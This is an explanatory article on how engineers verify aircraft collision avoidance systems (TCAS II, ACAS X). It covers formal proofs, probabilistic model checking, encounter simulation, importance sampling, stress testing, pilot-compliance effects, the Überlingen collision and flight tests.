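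TCAS II is also hard to read. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) quotes an engineer working for the FAA who says only a small group of people really understand TCAS II's logic. For a system this complex, the table's regular structure may be more useful than readable rules. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos calculated, in eight seconds, the probability of a near mid-air collision from each of the 8.7 million situations. Separate simulations would have taken about 17 years, even at one minute per situation. Engineers can repeat the calculation with a different model of how aircraft move to find the situations in which the policy depends most on its original assumptions.

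## Proving that the response rule behaves as intended

A proof can cover every case a model allows, including combinations of events that no tester would think to try, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out. Engineers have applied three kinds of proof to collision avoidance. Model checking explores every state a finite specification can reach. Hybrid-system proof adds the continuous motion of the aircraft, and probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a bad outcome is.

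### Requirements a computer can check

Engineers often write the requirements for a proof in *temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In one common version, A means "on every possible path into the future", E means "on at least one path", G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". Three requirements for a collision avoidance system might look like this:

| Formula | Plain reading |
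|---|---|
| AG (height ≤ 1,450 → not *faster descent*) | At or below 1,450 feet, the system never orders a faster descent |
| AG (*RA* → AF *clear*) | Every resolution advisory eventually ends |
| AG (*reversal* → *s* ≥ 10) | A reversal never follows another within ten seconds |

In the last formula, *s* counts the seconds since the previous reversal, and the check uses its value from before the new reversal resets it. The counter starts at its maximum of 10. Without this cap, the model would have infinitely many states, and 10 is high enough because the requirement treats all longer gaps alike.

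The second requirement can fail even when the policy works correctly. If the model lets another aircraft fly alongside forever, the advisory may never end. An engineer can exclude such flights from the model or use the weaker requirement AG (*RA* → EF *clear*), which requires only that the advisory can always end.

### Exploring every reachable state

A model checker starts from the specification's initial states, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until it finds no new ones. If any of these states breaks a requirement, the checker prints the steps that led to it. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a draft of the TCAS II requirements written in RSML, the table-based notation described earlier.

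The model had about 10⁶⁵ possible states, far too many to check one at a time, so the program handled them in sets. A logical formula described each set, much as "below 1,000 feet" describes many heights at once. Every check took less than seven minutes on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory.

The researchers modelled about 30% of the 400-page specification, mainly the part that combines advisories and presents them to the pilot. They let the part that tracks the other aircraft behave almost arbitrarily. This simplification is sound for requirements that something must never happen, because if none of the allowed behaviours can break such a requirement, the real behaviour cannot either, but it can produce false counterexamples.

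| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| No order to descend below 1,000 feet | Holds |
| No order to descend faster below 1,450 feet | Fails |
| An order to climb comes with a displayed target of at least 1,500 feet per minute | Fails |
| No situation allows two conflicting changes of state | Fails in an early draft, holds in a later one |
| Every round of calculation finishes | Holds |

The first failure came from a typing error, a "greater than" sign in place of "less than or equal to". The error blocked the faster descent for only one step. The researchers had already noticed it while translating the specification by hand.

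The second failure was previously unknown, as far as Heimdahl and Leveson could tell, and it takes three steps to appear. The system orders a descent and then a faster descent. The geometry changes, and one second later the system reverses to a climb, but the rule for the displayed target still selects a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot would receive an order to climb but see a target for descending. Heimdahl and Leveson had not designed their earlier checks to find faults that depend on such a sequence.

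The draft dated mainly from March 1993. The researchers had no access to later versions, so they could not tell whether either fault survived. They also could not check whether two aircraft would miss each other if the pilots obeyed, because their model took heights and threats as inputs and did not simulate aircraft motion.

### A safe region for a climb

A *hybrid system* combines discrete events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used such a model in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* to prove where each ACAS X advisory is safe. The optimised table was too large to put through a theorem prover, so they derived a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which obeying it prevents a near mid-air collision. They then compared the table's advice with these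 regions.

A simplified case shows how the derivation works. Two aircraft are flying level towards each other, *r* feet apart and closing at *c* feet per second. The other aircraft, the intruder, is *h* feet higher. The pilot receives an order to climb, responds at once with upward acceleration *a*, and stops accelerating at a climb rate of *v*. After *t* seconds the aircraft has gained a height of

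*y*(*t*) = ½*at*² while *t* < *v*/*a*

*y*(*t*) = *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*) afterwards

The two aircraft first reach the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision, 500 feet, at

*t*₁ = (*r* − 500) / *c*

The aircraft keeps climbing, so its height during the dangerous period is lowest at *t*₁. If it is already above the intruder by more than the vertical limit, 100 feet, it will stay clear. The advisory is therefore safe if

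*h* < *y*(*t*₁) − 100

Pilots may accelerate harder or climb faster than the advisory requires. Every such path lies above the minimum path, so the condition covers them too. The condition does not cover an intruder far above, because a pilot who climbed fast enough could reach the intruder's altitude.

With the usual assumptions, *a* is a quarter of *g*, or about 8 feet per second squared, and *v* is 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). If the aircraft are 10,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second, *t*₁ is 19 seconds and the climb gains 436 feet. The advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 336 feet higher.

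The full regions also cover descents, aircraft that are already climbing or descending, and paths that cross at an angle. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proofs and also checked that the quick formulas for testing a position are equivalent to the original definition, which refers to every future moment.

Allowing for a slow pilot shrinks the region. If the pilot in the example flies level for three seconds before responding, the limit falls from 336 feet to 261. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) uses a later, more conservative model, which lets the aircraft accelerate in the wrong direction at up to a third of *g* during the delay. In the worst case, the aircraft is descending at about 1,900 feet per minute when the pilot begins to comply, and the limit falls to 49 feet.

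### Comparing the table with the safe regions

The first comparison used a July 2014 version of the table and assumed that pilots respond immediately. It covered 4,461,600 head-on situations in which no advisory was yet active. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's output fell outside the safe region. No advisory could have guaranteed safety in 11,524 of these, but a different advisory would have in the other 32,782.

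The second comparison covered nearly every grid point of the next version, 648,591,384,375 in all. A point was a counterexample if the table's choice was not provably safe but another choice was. With a three-second pilot delay, about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples.

In one counterexample, which assumes no delay, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and 4,000 feet away horizontally, with that distance closing at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, they pass through the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. When they come within 500 feet horizontally, they are about 740 feet apart vertically. If the pilot instead follows the table's advisory not to climb, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The intruder descends to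 that height about 21 seconds after the advisory, when it is about 240 feet away, so the advisory has caused the conflict.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this case mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving that estimate.

The percentages do not measure how often ACAS X would fail in flight. Grid points are closer together in the more dangerous situations, and the percentages count every point equally, regardless of how often its situation occurs. The remaining 97.7% of points are not all safe, because they include those where no advisory would have helped. Many counterexamples are less serious than they appear, because the proof treats each advisory as final, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild one and strengthens it later. The comparison also left out the costs that ACAS X adds during flight, such as those for coordinating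 with another equipped aircraft.

ACAS X interpolates between grid points, so an advisory that is best at no corner of a grid cell can still be best in the middle. If all the corners share an advisory, checking the corners is enough. Otherwise the whole cell needs its own proof, which the researchers left for later work.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

These regions assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction by calculating the highest and lowest altitude each aircraft could reach at every moment. A separate calculation finds the periods when the aircraft could be close horizontally. If the two altitude ranges stay more than 100 feet apart throughout those periods, no permitted manoeuvre can cause a near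 mid-air collision. The method can handle turns, late responses and advisories to both aircraft.

The ranges widen quickly, so it may be impossible to guarantee safety against every manoeuvre, even when a pilot could easily avoid the other aircraft by reacting to it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, by Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, treats the encounter as a game between two pilots. The proof has to show that one pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid a collision whatever the other does within stated limits.

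In the first version with a manoeuvring intruder, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration any number of times, up to a maximum of *c*. The protected aircraft must choose its acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do. It can stay safe by accelerating at *a* + *c* instead of *a*, because it then gains height relative to the intruder at least as fast as it would against one flying straight. The formula for the safe region stays the same when expressed in terms of relative motion.

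Under that strategy, if the intruder can accelerate at an eighth of *g*, the protected aircraft needs three-eighths of *g*, but the standard pilot model assumes only a quarter for a first advisory. The protected aircraft must also keep accelerating at *c* after reaching the target rate, in case the intruder is doing the same. Over 20 seconds, an eighth of *g* adds about 4,800 feet per minute to the climb rate, which few airliners could achieve. Later versions limit the duration and the relative vertical speed. The proof shows that an aircraft with enough performance can escape, but an aircraft making an ordinary response to an ACAS X advisory might not.

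Another version lets the intruder vary the closing speed up to a maximum, but not turn round and chase. The advisory must then be safe at every speed in that range. In the earlier climb example, if the closing speed could rise from 500 to 700 feet per second, the limit would fall from 336 feet to about 200.

### Calculating the chance of a bad outcome

Probabilistic model checking gives each possible next state a probability and calculates the chance of eventually reaching a bad one. The calculation works backwards, like the one that produces the ACAS X table, but with the policy already fixed:

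*p*ₖ(*s*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′) × *p*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

Here *p*ₖ(*s*) is the chance of a near mid-air collision from situation *s* with *k* seconds left, *π*(*s*) is the advisory that the table selects, and *T* is the probability that this advisory leads to situation *s*′ one second later. Requirements can limit the probability. For example, P<0.001 [F *NMAC*] requires the chance of ever reaching a near mid-air collision to be below one in a thousand.

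Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt the 2011 version of ACAS X from published descriptions and checked it. From the worst starting situation, the chance of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 1,400. In cases where the pilot always responded at once, it was about 1 in 43 million, so late pilot responses account for almost all the remaining risk in this model.

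The chance of getting into a situation where the system wrongly stays silent, with a collision more than 10% likely, was at most 0.3%.

A third check looked for *split advisories*, in which the system issues an alert, withdraws it and then issues another. Many occurred because pilots responded late, but the researchers also found a case in which the pilot responded promptly. The system orders a climb, withdraws the order two seconds later because the intruder has stopped descending, and then orders a descent when the intruder starts descending again. The pilot receives opposite orders within a few seconds, but no reversal penalty applies because the first order was withdrawn before the second was issued. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that the penalties may have encouraged this, since ending one advisory and starting another carried a lower penalty than reversing. A temporal-logic rule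 against repeated reversals would miss the same behaviour if it counted only direct changes from one order to its opposite.

The results depend on how finely the model divides height and vertical speed. Averaged over the starting situations, the chance of a near mid-air collision was 4.9 in 10,000 on a fairly coarse grid and 2.9 in 10,000 on a much finer one. Nearly 39 million simulated encounters without a grid gave a chance of about 2.5 in 10,000. The coarse grid overestimated the risk in this case, but the researchers found no guarantee that it always would.

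A more basic weakness is that the check used essentially the same model of pilots and aircraft that the designers used to create the table. The check can therefore reveal consequences the designers overlooked, but not errors in their assumptions. The model also gives the system exact positions, so the calculated risk does not account for sensor error.

### Robots that warn, slow or stop

The same technique can help engineers choose a policy as well as check one. Mario Gleirscher, Radu Calinescu and colleagues have used it to design safety controllers for factory cells where people work beside a robot. They start from a hazard analysis, generate possible controllers, and select one that meets the safety requirements and scores well on other criteria. When the controller detects a hazard, it can move the cell to a safe state and, in some circumstances, let work resume afterwards. The proof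 therefore has to cover leaving a response level as well as entering it.

A small invented example shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose one controller stops the robot whenever a person approaches, and the stop comes too late once in 1,000 approaches. A second controller sounds a warning first and stops the robot only if the person keeps coming. Because it starts stopping later, 2 in 1,000 of its stops come too late. If 70% of people step back at the warning, the second controller fails in 0.3 × 0.002, or 0.6 in 1,000, of all approaches and stops the robot only 30% as often as the first. But if fewer than half of the people step back, it fails more often than the first.

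Random sensing errors are easy to add to such a model, but whether one miss makes another more likely matters as much as the scanner's average accuracy. Suppose a scanner misses a person in one scan out of ten and gets three scans per approach. If the misses are independent, all three scans fail in 1 of 1,000 approaches. If each miss makes the next scan 50% likely to miss too, perhaps because something is blocking the view, all three fail in 25 of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). The model checker calculates both figures exactly but cannot show which one describes the real scanner.

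### Adding sensor error to the safe region

The hybrid proofs of single advisories assume that the system has exact values for every position and speed. If each error has a firm limit, the proof still works, but the safe region shrinks. The next table adds errors to the earlier climb example one after another and shows how high the intruder can appear to be, relative to the climbing aircraft, while the advisory remains provably safe.

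| Errors allowed | Pilot responds at once | Three-second delay, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 336 feet above | 49 feet above |
| Height wrong by up to 100 feet | 236 feet above | 51 feet below |
| Also range wrong by up to 200 feet and closing speed by up to 20 feet per second | 208 feet above | 79 feet below |
| Also intruder's vertical speed wrong by up to 300 feet per minute | 119 feet above | 169 feet below |

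The error in vertical speed matters nearly as much as the error in height because it accumulates for almost 18 seconds. With all the errors and a late pilot response included, the climb can be proved safe only if the intruder already appears to be well below.

An earlier advisory would restore some of the region. A prompt pilot would have to start climbing about 11 seconds sooner to recover the lost 217 feet. That would undo much of the benefit of waiting, so requiring a proof for every advisory would lead to more nuisance alerts.

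Kouskoulas and colleagues similarly account for surveillance error by giving the intruder a range of possible starting altitudes. Their theorem holds for every altitude in the range, but it cannot show that the range contains the true starting altitude.

Many sensor errors have no firm limit. If height errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 feet, the intruder is more than 100 feet higher than it appears about 2.3% of the time, and the proof does not apply in those cases. The aircraft may still miss each other, since the proof allows for the worst case in everything else. The chance of a near mid-air collision, starting from a state that looks safe, is therefore no greater than the chance that at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false.

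That limit is useful only if the assumptions rarely fail. Judging by EUROCONTROL's compliance figures, the assumption about pilots could by itself make the limit very weak. For a faulty transponder or a phantom aircraft like the one near Washington, there is no firm bound on the error or reliable estimate of how often it occurs.

### Counterexamples without a complete guarantee

Supporters of these methods reply that a proof can be worth attempting even when it fails. Kouskoulas and colleagues, whose group had been the independent verification team for ACAS X since 2013, first hoped to show that the system gave safe advice wherever safe advice existed. Their first complete run took nearly a month, and they quickly learned from it that the system did not. They then tried to prove safety in particular regions and find patterns among the failures.

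One such search covered encounters between two aircraft that both carried ACAS X. In 29,295 of 589,560 situations, the advisories were not provably safe although a safe alternative existed. The researchers ran these through a full simulation of the system, which could change its advisories as the encounter developed, and 3,301 still ended in a near mid-air collision. In all 3,301, the aircraft were closing horizontally at only 10 to 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, two aircraft can stay within 500 feet of each other for ten seconds, and the system's assumptions about how long they would remain close were wrong. The developers set out to correct this in the final version.

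Slow encounters had also forced the designers of TCAS II to add the distance modification decades earlier, so testers could reasonably have tested such encounters first. Jeannin and colleagues report that simulation had found some of the problems that the early proofs exposed. But Kouskoulas and colleagues report that standard simulation and testing had missed hundreds of millions of unsafe situations in early versions, even when both aircraft flew straight.

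Failed proofs can also expose unstated assumptions. In the TCAS II study, one check failed because the simplified model let the advisory jump from a faster climb to a faster descent in a single step. The full specification prohibits this, but the part under test depended on the prohibition without stating it. Chan and colleagues argue that engineers should run such checks while writing a specification. Each false counterexample then shows them what one part requires of another, and they can repeat the check whenever either part changes.

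The safe regions are reusable for a similar reason. They depend on aircraft motion and pilot response, not on the contents of the table, so engineers can check each new version of the table against the same formulas. Jeannin and colleagues also discussed building the regions into ACAS X, for example by checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if it is not provably safe but another one is. This would give a strong guarantee whenever the model's assumptions hold. But the regions don't account for how disruptive an advisory is, and the replacement would rely on the same uncertain positions as the original.

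## Testing in simulation and flight

Simulation is less complete than a proof, but it lets engineers run the real avoidance software with noisy sensors, slow pilots and aircraft that turn. They can also estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic.

### Building realistic encounters

Aircraft rarely come close enough to each other to test a collision avoidance system. Engineers therefore generate encounters from an *encounter model*, a statistical model fitted to recorded traffic. The US models behind ACAS X draw on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, according to Katz and colleagues.

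Engineers model the flights with a *Bayesian network*, which describes how the probability of each quantity depends on the others. Drawing height and speed independently would produce impossible flights, such as an airliner doing 500 knots at 1,000 feet. One network draws the starting positions and speeds, and a second draws the changes from each moment to the next. If a controller is directing the aircraft, the model generates both flight paths together, because an instruction to one crew often depends on where the other aircraft is. If both crews are flying by sight, it draws the two paths separately.

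TCAS II has already altered some recorded tracks, so a model fitted to them would include avoidance manoeuvres even in the runs that should show what happens without the system. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes one remedy. EUROCONTROL's engineers started with more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. Wherever an aircraft had transmitted a message about a resolution advisory (RA), they removed the effect of that RA from the track before fitting the model.

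New types of aircraft have no recorded traffic to fit. Katz and colleagues note that engineers then have to rely on expert judgement.

### From encounters to a risk ratio

Engineers run each encounter with and without the system and count the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without the system. The system prevents 970 of these but causes 15 NMACs in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely:

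risk ratio = (30 + 15) / 1,000 = 4.5%

The 30 are *unresolved* NMACs and the 15 are *induced*. Engineers count them separately because they are much less willing to accept a system that creates a danger than one that fails to remove it. Under international guidelines described in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009), a system should resolve 90 of every 100 NMACs and induce no more than two. A system that only just met both goals would have a risk ratio of 12%.

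Simulation studies cited by Katz and colleagues estimate that TCAS II reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 12.5%) when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (1.6%) when both carry it and both crews respond. Using millions of encounters from the US model, Holland and colleagues calculated risk ratios of 3.60% for TCAS II and 1.48% for their ninth version of ACAS X. Compared with TCAS II, ACAS X induced half as many near mid-air collisions and left about two-thirds fewer unresolved.

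Estimating alert rates requires a different set of encounters from estimating the risk ratio, because most alerts occur when no collision is likely. EUROCONTROL built two versions of its model. In the version suited to estimating the risk ratio, the aircraft always pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. In the other, they pass up to 5 nautical miles apart, which shows how often the system would disturb ordinary flights.

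### Sampling rare cases more often

Even among close encounters, failures can be too rare to measure by counting them. Suppose the other aircraft makes a sudden late climb in 1 encounter out of 10,000, and the system fails in 20% of those encounters and in no others. The failure probability is then 1 in 50,000. In 100,000 ordinary simulations, a tester would expect two failures but have a 14% chance of seeing none.

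*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous cases common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester includes a late climb in half of the runs. In 10,000 runs there are about 5,000 late climbs and 1,000 failures. Because late climbs are far more common in the simulation than in reality, each failure counts for only a small fraction of one:

weight = true probability / simulated probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

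estimate = 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

The estimate has a typical error of about 3%. To do as well by ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 55 million runs.

The method works well only if the tester knows which cases are dangerous. Suppose late turns are just as rare as late climbs and defeat the system just as often, but the tester hasn't thought to make them more common in the simulation. The 10,000 runs would probably contain no failure from a late turn. The tester would then report half the true risk and still quote an error of 3%.

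Katz and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the *cross-entropy method*, which shifts the sampling after each round of simulations towards the kinds of encounter that came closest to failure. It can find dangers the tester did not expect, but only if some early runs come near them.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

A tester may also want to know how the system is most likely to fail. A failure that requires the other pilot to dive at the last second may be unavoidable and extremely improbable. One that requires only a few ordinary delays and errors is a better reason to change the design.

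Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present a method that searches for such failures, and they applied it to prototypes of ACAS X. A learning program controls the chance events in the simulator, such as sensor errors and the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and receives a score for each run:

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Each simulated step | The logarithm of the probability of that step's chance events |
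| The run ends in an NMAC | A fixed reward |
| The run ends safely | Minus the distance by which the aircraft missed |

The penalty for missing guides the program towards failures. Once it finds one, the logarithms push it towards more probable ones, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, a failure that needs one event with a 1 in 1,000,000 probability scores −13.8 before the reward. A failure that needs three events, each with a 1 in 20 probability, has a probability of 1 in 8,000 and scores −9.0, so the program ranks it higher.

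The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see or set. They controlled the simulation through its random seeds, the numbers that determine a random number generator's output. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to any moment by replaying them from the start. It tried many continuations from each moment and spent more time on those that had scored well.

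The team searched for near mid-air collisions in simulated two- and three-aircraft encounters and reported the results to the ACAS X developers while they could still change the design. A second version of the method runs two simulators side by side and searches for encounters in which the new system fails but the old one does not. The team used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS.

This kind of search cannot show that no failures remain, and it does not estimate the total probability of failure. Its ranking of failures depends on the probabilities in the simulator, so if the simulator makes slow pilot responses too rare, the search will rank the failures they cause too low.

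### The simulated pilot

Most evaluations use a standard pilot model from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It uses the delays and quarter-*g* acceleration that TCAS II assumes when choosing an RA, and 0.35 *g* for more urgent changes.

Real crews are less reliable. EUROCONTROL found that the rate of correct compliance was 55% eight seconds after an initial RA and no better after twelve. It also found that about 0.6% of flights operated with RAs switched off and about 1.4% with TCAS II out of service. The compliance figures come mostly from encounters that ended with more than 800 feet of vertical separation, so crews on a real collision course might respond better or worse.

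We can roughly estimate how much this matters by assuming that each pilot independently has an 80% chance of responding, and that an aircraft whose pilot does not respond is equivalent to one without TCAS II.

| Who responds | Share of encounters | Remaining risk | Contribution to the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots | 64% | 1/62 | 1.0% |
| One pilot | 32% | 1/8 | 4.0% |
| Neither pilot | 4% | 1 | 4.0% |
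| Total | 100% | | 9.0% |

The system now reduces risk by a factor of 11 instead of 62. Encounters in which neither pilot responds are 4% of the total but account for nearly half of the remaining risk. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* reports that the usual evaluations leave these encounters out. They combine runs in which both pilots respond perfectly with runs in which one does not respond.

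Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters between aircraft on course for a near mid-air collision, with pilots who varied in whether, when and how strongly they responded. Pilot behaviour was usually the largest source of risk, and it mattered much more than whether the aircraft carried the TCAS II or ACAS Xa collision avoidance system.

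In one of the ACAS Xa encounters, a slow response was worse than none. With two standard pilots, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically. When one pilot ignored the resolution advisory, the system reversed the other aircraft into a climb and they still passed 450 feet apart. But when that pilot responded late, the system had already begun to reverse both aircraft, and the new order to descend arrived just as the pilot was levelling off. The encounter ended in a near mid-air collision. Tests in which pilots either comply perfectly or do nothing would miss this failure.

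### Überlingen and the missing reversal

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS II version 7.0, which issued resolution advisories (RAs) for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, unaware of the RAs, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS II, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

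Version 7.0 was the first version that could reverse an RA between two equipped aircraft, partly to protect one crew when the other did not comply. The reversal did not work when both aircraft moved in the same vertical direction and stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. At Überlingen, a reversal could have directed the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev continued to descend.

A similar collision had nearly happened near Yaizu, Japan, in January 2001. A Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of its RA to climb, while a DC-10 followed its own RA to descend. Both carried an older version of TCAS II that could not reverse an RA in such an encounter. The crews avoided a collision by sight, with manoeuvres so abrupt that they injured 100 people.

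Engineers had known about the weakness in version 7.0 for two years before Überlingen. Chludzinski writes that a European monitoring project reported it in April 2000. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had also raised concerns about the reversal logic while evaluating version 7.0, but too late to change that version. Time and money had limited the laboratory's detailed analysis to encounters in which both pilots followed their RAs, so the analysis could not have found this failure, which occurs only when one pilot does not.

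### What version 7.1 changed

Version 7.1 detects when two aircraft are still converging despite an RA and reverses the RA for the crew that is following it. The other aircraft's RA then changes to match what that aircraft is already doing. The system reverses an RA only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA, to give the pilot time to respond, and at least four seconds remain before closest approach.

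The second main change replaced a confusing instruction. In version 7.0, crews heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when they needed to climb or descend more slowly, and some did the opposite. A study of French airspace found 15 such mistakes in 2004 and 2005. In version 7.1, crews hear "Level off, level off" instead.

To test the changes, the FAA simulated about 8.4 million encounters. These covered and slightly exceeded the usual range of speeds and accelerations in US airspace, with manoeuvres timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS II. Lincoln Laboratory analysed the results, looking for encounters that ended in an NMAC with one version but not the other.

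| Encounter | NMACs that version 7.1 removed | NMACs that version 7.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the RA | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft equipped | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft equipped, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

These counts show that the change helped in the situation engineers designed it for and did slight harm elsewhere. Because they come from deliberately difficult encounters, they do not show how much the risk would fall in ordinary traffic.

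Most of the 23 new failures involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when TCAS II issued an advisory to go the other way. The aircraft needed time to change direction, and the height tracker lagged behind, so the new logic treated both aircraft as moving the same way, as at Überlingen, and issued an unnecessary reversal. In 21 of the 23 cases, both aircraft reported their height in steps of 100 feet. Chludzinski considered the result undesirable but acceptable, because such equipment is rare on aircraft with the newer versions of TCAS II.

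In these tests, the change to "level off" removed 60 near mid-air collisions and added 17. But the simulated pilots either followed a resolution advisory perfectly or ignored it, and none misunderstood it and did the opposite. Engineers had introduced the phrase to prevent such misunderstandings, so the tests could not measure its intended benefit.

### Why it took nearly six years

The delay had institutional and technical causes. After version 7.0, the FAA closed its TCAS programme office, and the committee responsible for the US standard disbanded in 2001. When the European warning arrived, there was no clear way to act on it. Work on a correction began in Europe in January 2003, and the US committee was meeting again by April 2004.

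Each correction had side effects. An early draft also tried to prevent unhelpful reversals when both pilots comply, but Lincoln Laboratory found that this change made those encounters worse. The designers withdrew it because the problem had appeared only in simulation and they did not want to delay the rest. They also dropped another adjustment that improved some encounters but made many more worse. The designers went through four main drafts between July 2004 and February 2007.

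The testers also had to check version 7.1 against earlier versions still in use, with each of two height trackers and with pilots who did or did not respond. This required ten rounds of simulation. The new standard appeared in June 2008, just under six years after the Überlingen collision. In the five years after the collision, observers recorded eight more encounters of the same kind in European airspace.

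### ACAS Xa in European traffic

EUROCONTROL evaluated ACAS Xa on encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, running each one with both ACAS Xa and TCAS II version 7.1. When pilots followed their resolution advisories (RAs), ACAS Xa improved safety by 16 to 24%, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its satellite position. When one pilot did not respond, the improvement was about 47%. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer RAs.

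Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was the safer of the two when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL describes the difference as about a tenth the size of ACAS Xa's overall benefit. Other measures also favoured the older system:

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Very close encounters that triggered an RA | 97% | 85% |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft in which no TA came at least five seconds before the RA | 71 | 104 |
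| RAs for an aircraft climbing or descending slowly towards a level 1,000 feet from another | 1 | 6 |

The very close encounters without an RA all involved aircraft converging very slowly. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed no loss of safety from them, but the proofs of ACAS X had also revealed failures in slow encounters, so such encounters deserve particular attention in later tests.

Stroeve objects to the way such evaluations treat errors in reported height. Evaluators usually simulate an encounter without these errors, then add a random error to the final vertical separation. This assumes that the errors would not have changed the system's RAs. In one encounter in which only one pilot responded, ACAS Xa reversed that aircraft into a climb and the two aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. When the simulation included sensor errors, ACAS Xa sometimes ordered a faster descent instead, which led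 to an NMAC. The usual method adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 76 feet, which is far too small to reduce a separation of 1,376 feet to less than the 100 feet that defines an NMAC vertically.

Stroeve therefore simulated the height errors during each encounter. The estimated probability of an NMAC rose by these amounts compared with the usual method:

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
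|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the shortcut. The increases could also affect the European result, which relied on the same method. For example, suppose ACAS Xa appears to cause 20% fewer NMACs than TCAS II, but the true figures are higher by the amounts in the third row. The real advantage would then be about 11% (1 − 0.80 × 1.20 / 1.08).

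That calculation should not replace EUROCONTROL's estimate, because Stroeve's encounters were all at about 12,000 feet and did not reflect how often each type occurs. ACAS Xa also started from a considerably lower risk in encounters with turns or changes of vertical speed, so the same absolute increase in risk is a larger percentage. But the possible error is large enough to justify repeating the European study with the sensor errors included in the simulation.

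### Flight tests

Flight tests show whether the simulator's assumptions hold in a real aircraft. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two main series. According to Katz and colleagues, the team used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools, learned what pilots thought of the alerts, and found several performance problems. The test aircraft had to stay safely apart, so the team did not test the most dangerous encounters in flight.

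Operational evaluation tests the system on ordinary flights with unscripted traffic. During nine months of flights across the United States, evaluators found that ACAS Xa's traffic advisory logic needed changes and its trackers needed further adjustment. An earlier trial of TCAS II had exposed surveillance problems and led engineers to raise the height below which the system issues no resolution advisories (RAs). Such height limits later kept TCAS II from issuing an RA before the Washington collision.

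Engineers can also test a system on scheduled flights without letting it influence the crew. In early trials of TCAS II on two Boeing 727s, they placed the displays where only trained observers could see them. This is a safe way to count unnecessary alerts, but it doesn't show how pilots would respond.

These tests are much too small to measure the rate of rare failures. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample with no failures, the true failure rate could still have been about 1%.

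### How much failure-free testing is enough

That figure comes from a simple rule. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure probability that the tests cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. The world's jet airliners together fly about 75 million hours a year, so they would take 40 years to log that many. A single failure would mean much more testing, and a change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

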